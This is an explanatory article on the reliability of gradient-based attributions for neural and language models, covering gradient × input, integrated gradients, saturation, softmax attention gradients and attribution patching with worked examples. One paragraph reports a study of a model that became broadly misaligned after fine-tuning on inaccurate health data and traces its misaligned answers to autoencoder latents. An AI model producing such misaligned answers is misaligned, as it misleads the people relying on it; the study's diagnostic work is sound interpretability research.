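# The reliability of gradient-based explanations of large models: saturation, noise and comparison with perturbation

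## What gradient-based explanations are and how they are checked

A gradient-based explanation of a neural network is a list of scores, one for each part of the input or of the network, that estimate how much each part mattered for one output. The scores are computed from gradients, the rates at which the output would change if single numbers in the computation changed slightly. Researchers first used these explanations on image classifiers, to map which pixels a label depended on. They now also use them on large language models, where the parts are tokens (the words and word fragments the model takes as input) or units inside the model. Researchers usually check the scores by perturbation, which means removing a token or altering a unit and measuring how the output changes.

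In a standard example, GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An explanation could identify which of the fourteen tokens mattered for that prediction, or which of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one token position to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives a detailed account of the heads, which its researchers found by searching backwards from the output step by step. According to the summary in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal against the repeated name, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the last position. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024)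 matches its own results to individual heads, including heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 as name movers. Gradient-based methods are meant to produce a rough version of such an account in seconds.

The output to be explained must be a single number. A language model produces a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a common choice here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that contributions that are equal for both names cancel out of this difference.

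### Gradient and gradient × input

The gradient of a chosen output $f$ with respect to one input value $x_i$ is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the actual input. A token enters the model as a vector of several hundred numbers, so its gradient is also a vector. Researchers commonly reduce this vector to one score per token by taking its length.

A gradient is a slope, and a slope alone does not measure a contribution. To estimate what removing $x_i$ would do, start from the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the function as a straight line near the input:

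$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Setting $x_i$ to zero and leaving everything else alone means $\delta_i = -x_i$, with every other $\delta$ zero. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The right-hand side is gradient × input. For a token, it is the dot product of the token's vector with its gradient vector.

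For a linear function the approximation is exact. Take $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at the point $(1, 2)$, where the output is 7:

| Input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Output with the input at zero | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The last column equals gradient × input in both rows. The gradient alone ranks the inputs in the opposite order, which is also valid. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where the investor has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$. The next dollar should go into $x_2$, because its slope of 10 is the larger one. But $x_1$ accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and $x_2$ for 10,000.

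Ancona and colleagues also proved a result about gradient × input, three related backpropagation methods and the removal of one feature at a time. The model must be linear, or behave linearly on the task, for the scores from any of these methods to add up correctly for every possible set of removed features. All the methods then give the same scores. A very shallow network that they trained on film reviews came close to this in practice.

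Gradient-based explanations therefore fail for two reasons. Sometimes the function curves between the actual input and the altered one, so the gradient at the actual input predicts the change in output badly. At other times the gradient is accurate, but no local derivative can answer the question being asked. Even a product of two inputs can produce a failure. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, gradient × input assigns 1 to each input, and removing either one lowers the output by 1. But the two scores sum to 2 while the output is only 1, because removing both inputs also lowers the output by only 1.

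### The parts of a Transformer

Language models such as GPT-2 are Transformers, and much of a Transformer is linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the Transformer in terms of its residual stream, a running total kept at each token position. The total starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, then the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total at the final position into logits.

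An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream by matrix multiplication: a query $q_i$ for the position that receives information, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each position that can supply it. The softmax function turns the matches between query and keys into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

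where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position $i$. In the example, a name mover head at the last position puts most of its weight on "Mary".

The MLP in GPT-2 multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a curved activation function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers that come out of $g$ are the neurons. Many newer models, the Llama family among them, use a gated MLP, which computes two projections of the input and multiplies them entry by entry:

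$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(g(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}.$$

A normalisation layer precedes each attention block and each MLP. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply a learned rescaling. Because the divisor depends on every entry, changing one entry rescales all of them.

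The nonlinear operations are the softmax, the product of attention weights and values, the activation function, the gate, and the division in the normalisation layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of alternatives to the plain gradient, changes the backward computation at such operations.

### Removing tokens and replacing activations

Perturbation-based attribution measures the effect of changing the input directly instead of approximating it with a gradient. It runs the model on the full prompt and again without token $i$, then records the difference $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$. A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n$ extra runs. Deleting a token shifts every later token one place to the left. One can instead replace the token with a mask, a padding token or a plausible alternative word, and these variants may give different results. Gradient × input estimates the effect of a different change,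 replacing the token's embedding with an all-zero vector, which does not represent a word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, rates token removal as "ground truth" and in the same table lists unnatural inputs as its weakness. Both entries are fair, because removal measures exactly how the model responds to the altered prompt, which may differ from how it responds to an ordinary one.

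For components inside the model, the counterpart is activation patching, which also goes by the names causal tracing and interchange intervention, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note. It needs a second prompt that differs in one respect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The procedure for one head is to run the model on the second prompt and store the head's output, run it on the original prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own, let all later layers recompute, and see how far the logit difference moves. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, for a component $n$, an original prompt $x$ and a second prompt $x'$,

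$$I(n) = f\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x'))\big) - f(x),$$

where "do" marks the forced replacement. The patch can also go in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the second. Nanda did this for the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers the information that decides between the two names sits at the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the last position, which fits the location of the S-inhibition heads.

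Each patch costs a run of the model. That is nothing for 144 heads, but Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons, taking each position separately, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. Attribution patching replaces all of those runs with a Taylor estimate:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x)}.$$

This is gradient × input with the value from the second prompt in place of zero. The sign is reversed because $I$ measures output after the change minus output before. The method needs two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get every gradient, followed by multiplication. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. He presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses,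 which can be tested by, for example, running real patches on the highest-scoring components.

Researchers still divide the work this way on current models. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They described its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a mix of many directions called latents. They typically use about two million latents, too many to ablate one by one. So they used gradients to estimate how much each latent had raised the probability of 35 misaligned answers relative to aligned answers to the same prompts. They then took the top 100 latents and pushed the activations along each of those directions to see whether behaviour changed. Many of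 the 100 did change it, more than among 100 latents picked by difference in activation. This supports using the gradient estimate to find latents that affect behaviour, but it does not show how accurate the individual estimates were, because nobody measured the effects of the exact ablations.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses gradients to rank attention heads in translation models, and the results correlate moderately to strongly with measured changes in accuracy. In a test that set three heads to values from 0.01 to 0.99, gradients for single examples changed sign within that range, while gradients accumulated over examples varied monotonically. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use a small number of real patches to correct attribution patching's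 estimates, which can be far off, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Three questions about a score

It helps to keep apart three things that a reader may want from a gradient score.

A gradient-based score can be read as a measure of local sensitivity, a prediction, or a measure of reliance. Local sensitivity is how the output would respond to a tiny change. The gradient gives this by definition, so no experiment with deleted words can refute it. As a prediction, the score should match the effect of a real change, such as removing a token or patching a head. Experiments can settle whether it does, for one kind of change at a time. As a measure of reliance, the score should show what the model depends on when it produces its answer. Researchers call an attribution faithful to the extent that it does.

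Reliance has no direct measurement, so practice falls back on perturbation. Two common scores for token rankings are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $r$ is the set of top-ranked tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone}).$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens lowers the output a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens nearly preserves it. In the linear example, gradient × input ranks $x_2$ first, which gives a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 3. The plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first, which gives 3 and 4, worse on both measures.

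Which explanation method performs better can depend on how much of the input is removed. Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels of a handwritten digit in the order that each method ranked them. The ranking from single-pixel removal lowered the class score faster at first. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, lowered it more. Removing one white pixel among many hardly changes the score, and its effect appears only when neighbouring pixels are removed too.

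Some work treats prediction and reliance as equivalent by definition. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on vision models, define a method's fidelity as its ability to give high scores to features whose removal greatly reduces performance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are more cautious. They say that every attribution is relative to choices such as the reference input, and that it can be read causally only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

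For the Mary and John prompt, for example, *Interpretability in the Wild* describes backup name mover heads, which normally do not copy the name but take over when someone removes the regular name movers. The effect of removing a regular name mover therefore understates its contribution in the intact model. The measured effect also depends on the choice of second prompt. Both prompts call for a name, so a component that only signals that a name comes next has nearly the same activation on each. Activation patching and attribution patching therefore both give it an effect close to zero, although without it the model might not produce a name at all.

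## Saturation, or why an important input can have a small gradient

A function saturates when it levels off, so that a very small change to an input leaves the output almost unchanged, although a larger change would alter it. Gradient × input then gives a score near zero even to an input on which the output depends entirely. Integrated gradients (IG), the standard remedy, recovers the missing score in simple cases, but the result depends on the reference input, the number of steps, and stretches of the path from the reference to the actual input where the output does not change.

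### Two functions that level off

For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, so this one input accounts for all of the output. The derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, is 5 at $x = 0$ but only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Gradient × input is therefore 0.034, about a thirtieth of the real effect. The gradient correctly measures local sensitivity, since raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 adds only about 0.0003 to the output. But it fails to predict the effect of removing the input, which in this case can be measured correctly by setting $x$ to zero.

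For $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, removing a single input also fails to show its importance. The inputs sum to 2, above the cap of 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the sum to 1, which leaves the output at 1, and the same holds for $x_2$. The output falls to zero only when both inputs are set to zero.

This can happen in text whenever a prompt gives the same clue twice and either mention is enough for the answer. The backup name mover heads create a similar problem inside GPT-2 small. So if neither the gradient nor a single removal shows an effect, that is only weak evidence that the input is unimportant, because redundancy can make both measurements small even when the input matters.

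### Saturation at the output

Inside a Transformer, attention weights and activation functions can saturate. The output can saturate too, if the quantity to be explained is a probability. Suppose only two tokens compete, and let $z$ be the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of the other. The probability of the chosen token is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

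By the chain rule, the gradient of $p$ with respect to every input carries this factor. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999, so a confident prediction shrinks every score by a factor of 250. The log-probability saturates only at the confident end:

| Quantity explained | Derivative with respect to $z$ | At $p = 0.001$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
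| Logit difference $z$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a logit difference of 6.9. Suppose that removing one word would reduce this difference to zero, and that the difference responds linearly to the word. The probability would then fall by 0.499 and the log-probability by 0.692, but the gradient estimate for each is 0.007. The gradient estimate for the logit difference is 6.9, which is exact.

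Within a single prompt and with two candidates, the shrinkage does not affect the ranking of tokens, because all scores shrink equally. The trouble starts when someone averages scores over many prompts, since the most confident predictions then count for almost nothing. With a full vocabulary the picture is slightly different. The gradient of the log-probability becomes an average of logit-difference gradients over all competing tokens,

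$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_{i} p_i\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_i),$$

and the gradient of the probability is $p_t$ times that. The two always rank inputs identically at a given point, but their ranking can differ from that of the target logit alone. The logit difference does not saturate in this way, and shared contributions cancel out of it, but it is informative only if the chosen competitor is the relevant one.

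### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in 2017. It starts from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is the average gradient along that line, multiplied by the distance that the input travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

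The formula follows from an attempt to divide up the change in output. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big).$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores. Hence

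$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness, and it holds for functions with isolated kinks, such as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Along the line from the reference $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each input scores 0.5.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided between the inputs. A path that first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $x_2$ would give scores of 1 and 0, which also sum to 1. The straight-line path gives an equal split because it raises both inputs at the same rate.

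A computer evaluates the integral at a limited number of points. With five steps and the gradient taken at the middle of each, the first worked function gives

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(3.033 + 1.116 + 0.410 + 0.151 + 0.056) = 0.953,$$

against an exact value of 0.993. Many implementations use the far end of each step instead of the middle, which converges more slowly here:

| Steps | Gradient at midpoints | Gradient at right endpoints |
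|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 0.991 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.969 |

A one-step approximation of IG that uses the right endpoint evaluates the gradient only at the actual input, so with a zero reference it equals gradient × input. Because of completeness, an approximation can be checked by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output between the input and the reference. Practitioners call the gap the convergence delta. A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but not sufficient, since errors in individual scores can cancel.

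The choice of reference can matter even more than the number of steps. Starting the first function at $x' = 0.5$ instead of 0 gives a score of 0.075, because most of the function's rise happens before that point. An input that equals its reference value always scores zero, however the model uses it. In an example from *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024), the dark pixels of a black dog's body get no score because the reference image is also black. An IG score therefore explains the difference between the model's output for this input and its output at the reference, which is useful only if the reference represents something the reader wants to compare the input with.

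### Setting the saturation by hand

Saturation is hard to study in a trained network because nobody knows the correct attribution scores. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by building small recurrent networks with weights set by hand. Two of the networks detect whether a string of the letters a to d contains any of four ordered pairs, such as an a followed somewhere later by a b. Both give the right answer on every string.

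The first network keeps running counts that increase in steps of $\tanh(u)$. A larger $u$ causes more saturation, because $\tanh$ flattens out as it approaches 1. The slope of $\tanh(ux)$ at $x = 1$ is 0.44 for $u = 0.7$ and less than 0.000004 for $u = 8$. On the string "accb", gradient × input gave every letter a score of zero at $u = 8$, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at $u = 64$.

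But the IG scores were not stable. As $u$ grew, they shifted from the a to the b. They differed visibly even between $u = 8$, 16 and 64, where the unit of counting changes by less than 0.001 and the output hardly changes. The networks agree on real strings, where a letter is either present or absent. But along its path IG also evaluates them on fractions of letters, where $\tanh(u\alpha)$ rises much earlier for a large $u$ than for a small one, so the scores can differ.

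Hao also found a case that matches the second worked function. The string "aacb" contains two a's, and either one forms a pair with the b. Removing one a changes nothing, so single-letter removal and gradient × input both gave the a's a score of zero.

To compare methods over 100 random strings, Hao kept deleting the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained. A lower percentage of deleted letters means better scores:

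| Method | Counting network | State-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Removing one letter at a time | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The second network solves the same task by simulating a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as letters arrive. IG was close to optimal on one network and close to random on the other. How well IG works under saturation evidently depends on how the network computes its answer, which we usually don't know for a trained model.

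Another network, which predicts the next closing bracket, saturates so strongly that every gradient-based method, including IG, gave only zero scores. By completeness, the exact integral cannot give all zeros when the output differs from its value at the reference. A likely cause is that the sampled points all missed a very short, steep stretch of the path. The same thing happens if the 5 in the first worked function is changed to 500. The output still rises from 0 to 1, but five midpoint steps give a total below $10^{-19}$.

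### Why flat stretches still contribute

Even with enough steps, IG does not fully solve the saturation problem. Where the output is flat along the path, $g'(\alpha)$ is near zero, but it is a sum over all inputs, so large positive and negative terms can cancel in it. The flat part can therefore still add to the attributions of individual inputs, contrary to the usual intuition that the gradients there are zero.

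Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters in three image classifiers. For 2,500 images they found the point on the path where the target logit first passed 90 per cent of its total change, and computed IG separately before and after it. Completeness says that the scores from the later part sum to only 10 per cent of the total. In overall size, though, they were larger than the scores from the earlier part:

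| Network | Average position of the 90% point | Size of later scores relative to earlier ones | Faithfulness, earlier part only | Faithfulness, full IG | Faithfulness, later part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

The faithfulness score is the area between the curves for deleting the top-ranked pixels first and deleting the bottom-ranked pixels first, and higher is better. The later, flat part of the path gave the worst rankings on all three networks, and its attribution scores also changed most when Miglani and colleagues added small random noise to the image. Yet full IG resembled the later part more than the earlier one, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 against 0.63 on Inception-v3. Much of the attribution IG gave for these networks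 came from a region where the model's output had nearly stopped changing.

Gradients from a flat stretch can reflect an input's real effect on the output. Adding two inputs to the second worked function gives $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 3x_3 - 3x_4$. Along the diagonal from zero, the new terms cancel, and the output is flat from $\alpha = 0.5$ onwards. IG gives $x_3$ a score of 3, which matches the drop in output when $x_3$ is removed. Half of that score comes from the flat stretch, and cutting the path where the output reaches 90 per cent of its final value would reduce the score to 1.35. The evidence that the flat part was harmful in the image networks comes from the deletion and noise tests, which might give a different result in a language model.

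Applying IG to a probability instead of a logit multiplies the target logit's gradient by $p(1-p)$, which reduces the contribution of the flat part of the path if $p$ is close to 1 there. Miglani and colleagues note that this does not always help, because the output can also level off at an intermediate probability, where the factor is largest.

### Changing the weights or the path

If flat stretches contribute too much, one can give them less weight. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply the gradient at each point by the rate at which the output is changing there:

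$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{df}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

They also place most of the steps where the output changes fastest. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they deleted pixels in order of rank and measured the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better. For ResNet-101, the area was 0.181 with IG, 0.148 with the path cut at 90 per cent and 0.108 with the new method. In a separate comparison on the same network, the new weights alone lowered the area from 0.167 to 0.135, and better-placed steps lowered it further to 0.110. Better-placed steps also lowered the area for ordinary IG, from 0.167 to 0.146, so part of the improvement comes from sampling the integral better.

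The formula given by Walker and colleagues does not support their statement that the method keeps completeness. Its scores sum over all inputs to $\int_0^1 (df/d\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$, which is 2.5 for the first worked function, although the output changes by 0.993. The scores therefore cannot be read as shares of the change in output, but the measured results still hold because deletion tests use only the ranking of the inputs.

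*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution methods by how they divide the output change $\delta f$ among the inputs on each small step of the path. Ordinary IG assigns shares roughly in proportion to the gradients. On a flat step, these shares can be enormous and opposite in sign, so their product with a tiny $\delta f$ is still large. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) uses squared gradients instead. No share can then be negative or exceed 1, so a flat step adds almost nothing. However, all inputs get the same sign on a given step, even an input that was pushing the output the other way.

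Some reweightings of the path don't help with saturation. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average IG over reference inputs drawn from the straight line, and prove that this is equivalent to weighting the points on the original path. With uniform sampling, a point at position $\alpha$ gets weight $\alpha$, because it counts only when the sampled reference lies before it. If the noise at each point is independent, the variance falls to $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha$, a third of its former value. But the weights favour the end near the actual input, which is often the saturated end, and the first worked function scores 0.192 instead of 0.993. Even where the gradient is constant, the score falls by half, so the noise grows relative to the score.

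Another option is to change the path. IG², a method by Zhuo and Ge, starts at the actual input and alters it step by step so that its activations in the network's second-to-last layer move towards those of an example from a different class. The altered inputs form the path, and the last one is the reference. Each step follows a direction in which the model's internal representation changes quickly, so the path tends to leave flat regions early.

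Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit of their path with $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3, 3)$. On the straight line from $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is always the larger term, so IG gives 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. These scores satisfy completeness, but they give no credit to $x_2$ as a backup, even though it would keep the output at 2 if $x_1$ were set to 0. Zhuo and Ge's path ends at $(0,1)$ and gives $x_2$ a positive score. Removing the inputs one after the other and averaging over the two possible orders supports their result, since it gives 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

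On ImageNet, the deletion score fell from 0.205 with ordinary IG to 0.115 with IG². Straight-line IG with real examples of the other class as references reached 0.116, so the curved path added almost nothing on this test. It did better on insertion, which restores the top-ranked pixels first, scoring 0.656 against 0.557, where higher is better. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, IG² scored 0.140 on deletion, against 0.141 for the sampled references and 0.159 for ordinary IG, so nearly all of the gain on text came from the better reference. The deletion test is also somewhat circular, because a path that targets the features to which the model is most sensitive may do well on it by construction. *EAP-GP* (2025) applies the same kind of path to connections inside language models, where straight paths also passed through saturated regions.

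### Integrated gradients on language models

Both the reference and the path are harder to justify for text than for images. A darkened photograph is still a photograph, but a vector halfway between the embedding of "Mary" and a vector of zeros isn't the embedding of any token. IG usually moves all the tokens of a prompt along such lines at once, so it evaluates the model on inputs that no text could produce, except at the end of the path. This is risky because two models can agree on every real input and still get different IG scores, as Hao's counting networks show.

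Discretized IG addresses this by routing the path through the embeddings of real words. According to *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), it keeps completeness but needs a lot of computation, because it searches for nearby words at each stage. The study uses the language model RoBERTa and considers four reference inputs: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the mean of all token embeddings. It recommends a reference whose output is close to zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. This condition is sensible but weak, because very different references can satisfy it.

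Models trained on masked text have a natural starting point for IG, the embedding of the mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it to apply IG to a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position and so learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". The paper also says that the model trained on every state along the path. Its own formula contradicts this, because the path includes mixtures of the mask and word embeddings, and training covers only the mask and the word themselves. Ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token, have no trained starting point. As the paper points out, zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs to these models, not learned signs of absence.

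Researchers who explain autoregressive models make do with substitutes. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-text token because it is considered neutral and every model has one. Its neutrality is doubtful. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prefer to replace removed words with padding tokens, because tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text can act as attention sinks, positions that draw a large share of attention regardless of their content.

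Language models need many more steps than the 20 to 50 common in tests. *Self-Critique and Refinement* tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the convergence delta changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen 2.5 converged more slowly and erratically, and the study used 1,000 steps for it. The number of steps needed also varies within a single model. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

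Some conclusions need fewer steps, because an average over many cases can settle before the individual scores do. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) combines IG with attribution patching and reports a difference in similarity between attributions. The difference was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, and between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven, so stopping at three steps would have shown less than half of the effect.

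Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Liu and colleagues timed the two passes at 0.069 and 0.027 seconds for one short prompt on a single graphics card, so 500 steps without batching would take about 48 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for a plain gradient.

The extra computation does not always give a better explanation. When Liu and colleagues compared IG with gradient × input on six language models, IG was clearly ahead in only one of twelve settings. They used a zero reference and took gradients at the right endpoints of 20 steps, and they suspect that attention sinks distort the gradients near the zero end of the path. Normalisation may add to the problem. RMSNorm divides a vector by its own size, so halving an embedding hardly changes what the first attention block receives. Much of the change happens close to zero, where 20 evenly spaced points sample it poorly.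 Since the models in *Self-Critique and Refinement* needed 500 steps or more, the comparison by Liu and colleagues does not show how much of IG's weak result is due to a bad path and how much to too few steps.

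## Why gradients through softmax attention can vanish

An attention head's output is linear in the values it copies, so gradients estimate the effect of changing those values well. The gradient through the softmax that produces the attention weights, however, can be close to zero for two reasons. First, a weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes in its score, so the gradient can badly underestimate the effect of a real patch. Second, several positions may supply the same information, so changing one score really does have almost no effect.

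Either way, gradient-based attributions understate the effect of components that steer attention. In the Mary and John example, the S-inhibition heads matter because their signal changes where the name mover heads attend. The gradient for this effect must pass back through the name movers' softmax.

### The gradient of an attention score

Take one head and the position whose output it computes. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, which is the match between query and key before the softmax, and let $s_j$ be the resulting weight. The head's output is $o = \sum_k s_k v_k$. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the explained output $z$ with respect to the weight $s_k$:

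$$g_k = \frac{\partial z}{\partial s_k} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial o}\cdot v_k.$$

This is the rate at which $z$ would rise if position $k$ received more weight and no other weight changed. In a softmax the other weights do change, since they must sum to one. Raising $a_j$ raises $s_j$ and takes weight from every other position in proportion to what that position holds:

$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = s_k\big(\mathbf{1}[k=j] - s_j\big).$$

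The chain rule adds up the effects on $z$ through all the weights:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k g_k\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = s_j g_j - s_j\sum_k s_k g_k = s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to one, so only differences between positions appear in the result. If every position would contribute equally to $z$, moving attention between them does not change $z$.

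The term for $k=j$ is zero, and the remaining positions hold a total weight of $1-s_j$. Let $m_j$ be the average of $g_k$ over those other positions, weighted by their attention. The gradient then becomes a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,(g_j - m_j).$$

The factor $s_j(1-s_j)$ is small when the attention weight $s_j$ is near 0 or 1, and it has the same form as the $p(1-p)$ that shrinks gradients of a confident output probability. The factor $g_j - m_j$ is small when the other attended positions are good substitutes for position $j$.

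The exact effect of changing one score has a similar form. Suppose a patch moves $a_j$ alone, so that its weight goes from $s_j$ to $s'_j$. The other positions keep their proportions, so $m_j$ stays the same. If the rest of the model responds linearly to the weights, the output changes by

$$\Delta z = (s'_j - s_j)\,(g_j - m_j).$$

The exact effect and the gradient both contain $g_j - m_j$, so good substitutes make both small. The factor $s_j(1-s_j)$ appears only in the gradient. It is the slope at the starting point, and for a large patch it may poorly predict the actual change in weight.

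### Saturated weights

Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.99 and 0.01, and $g_1 - g_2 = 1$. A patch that lowers the score of position 1 by $2\ln 99 = 9.19$ swaps the two weights and changes the output by $-0.98$. The gradient with respect to that score is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.0099$, so the predicted change is $0.0099 \times (-9.19) = -0.091$, less than a tenth of the actual change.

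| Weight on position 1 | After the patch | Change in score | Change in $z$ | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −4.60 | −0.49 | −1.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −9.19 | −0.98 | −0.091 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −13.81 | −0.998 | −0.014 |

The estimate is good for the small change in the first row. In the second row it is more than double the true value, because the softmax is steep at the start and flattens along the way. Such overestimates do little harm when someone checks the top-ranked components with real patches, but an underestimate can keep an important component off the list to be checked.

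The gradient can also underestimate the effect of patching a position to which the head gives little weight. If position 2 has a weight of 0.01 and a patch to its key would raise that weight to 0.99, the gradient estimate is again $-0.091$, while the actual effect is $-0.98$.

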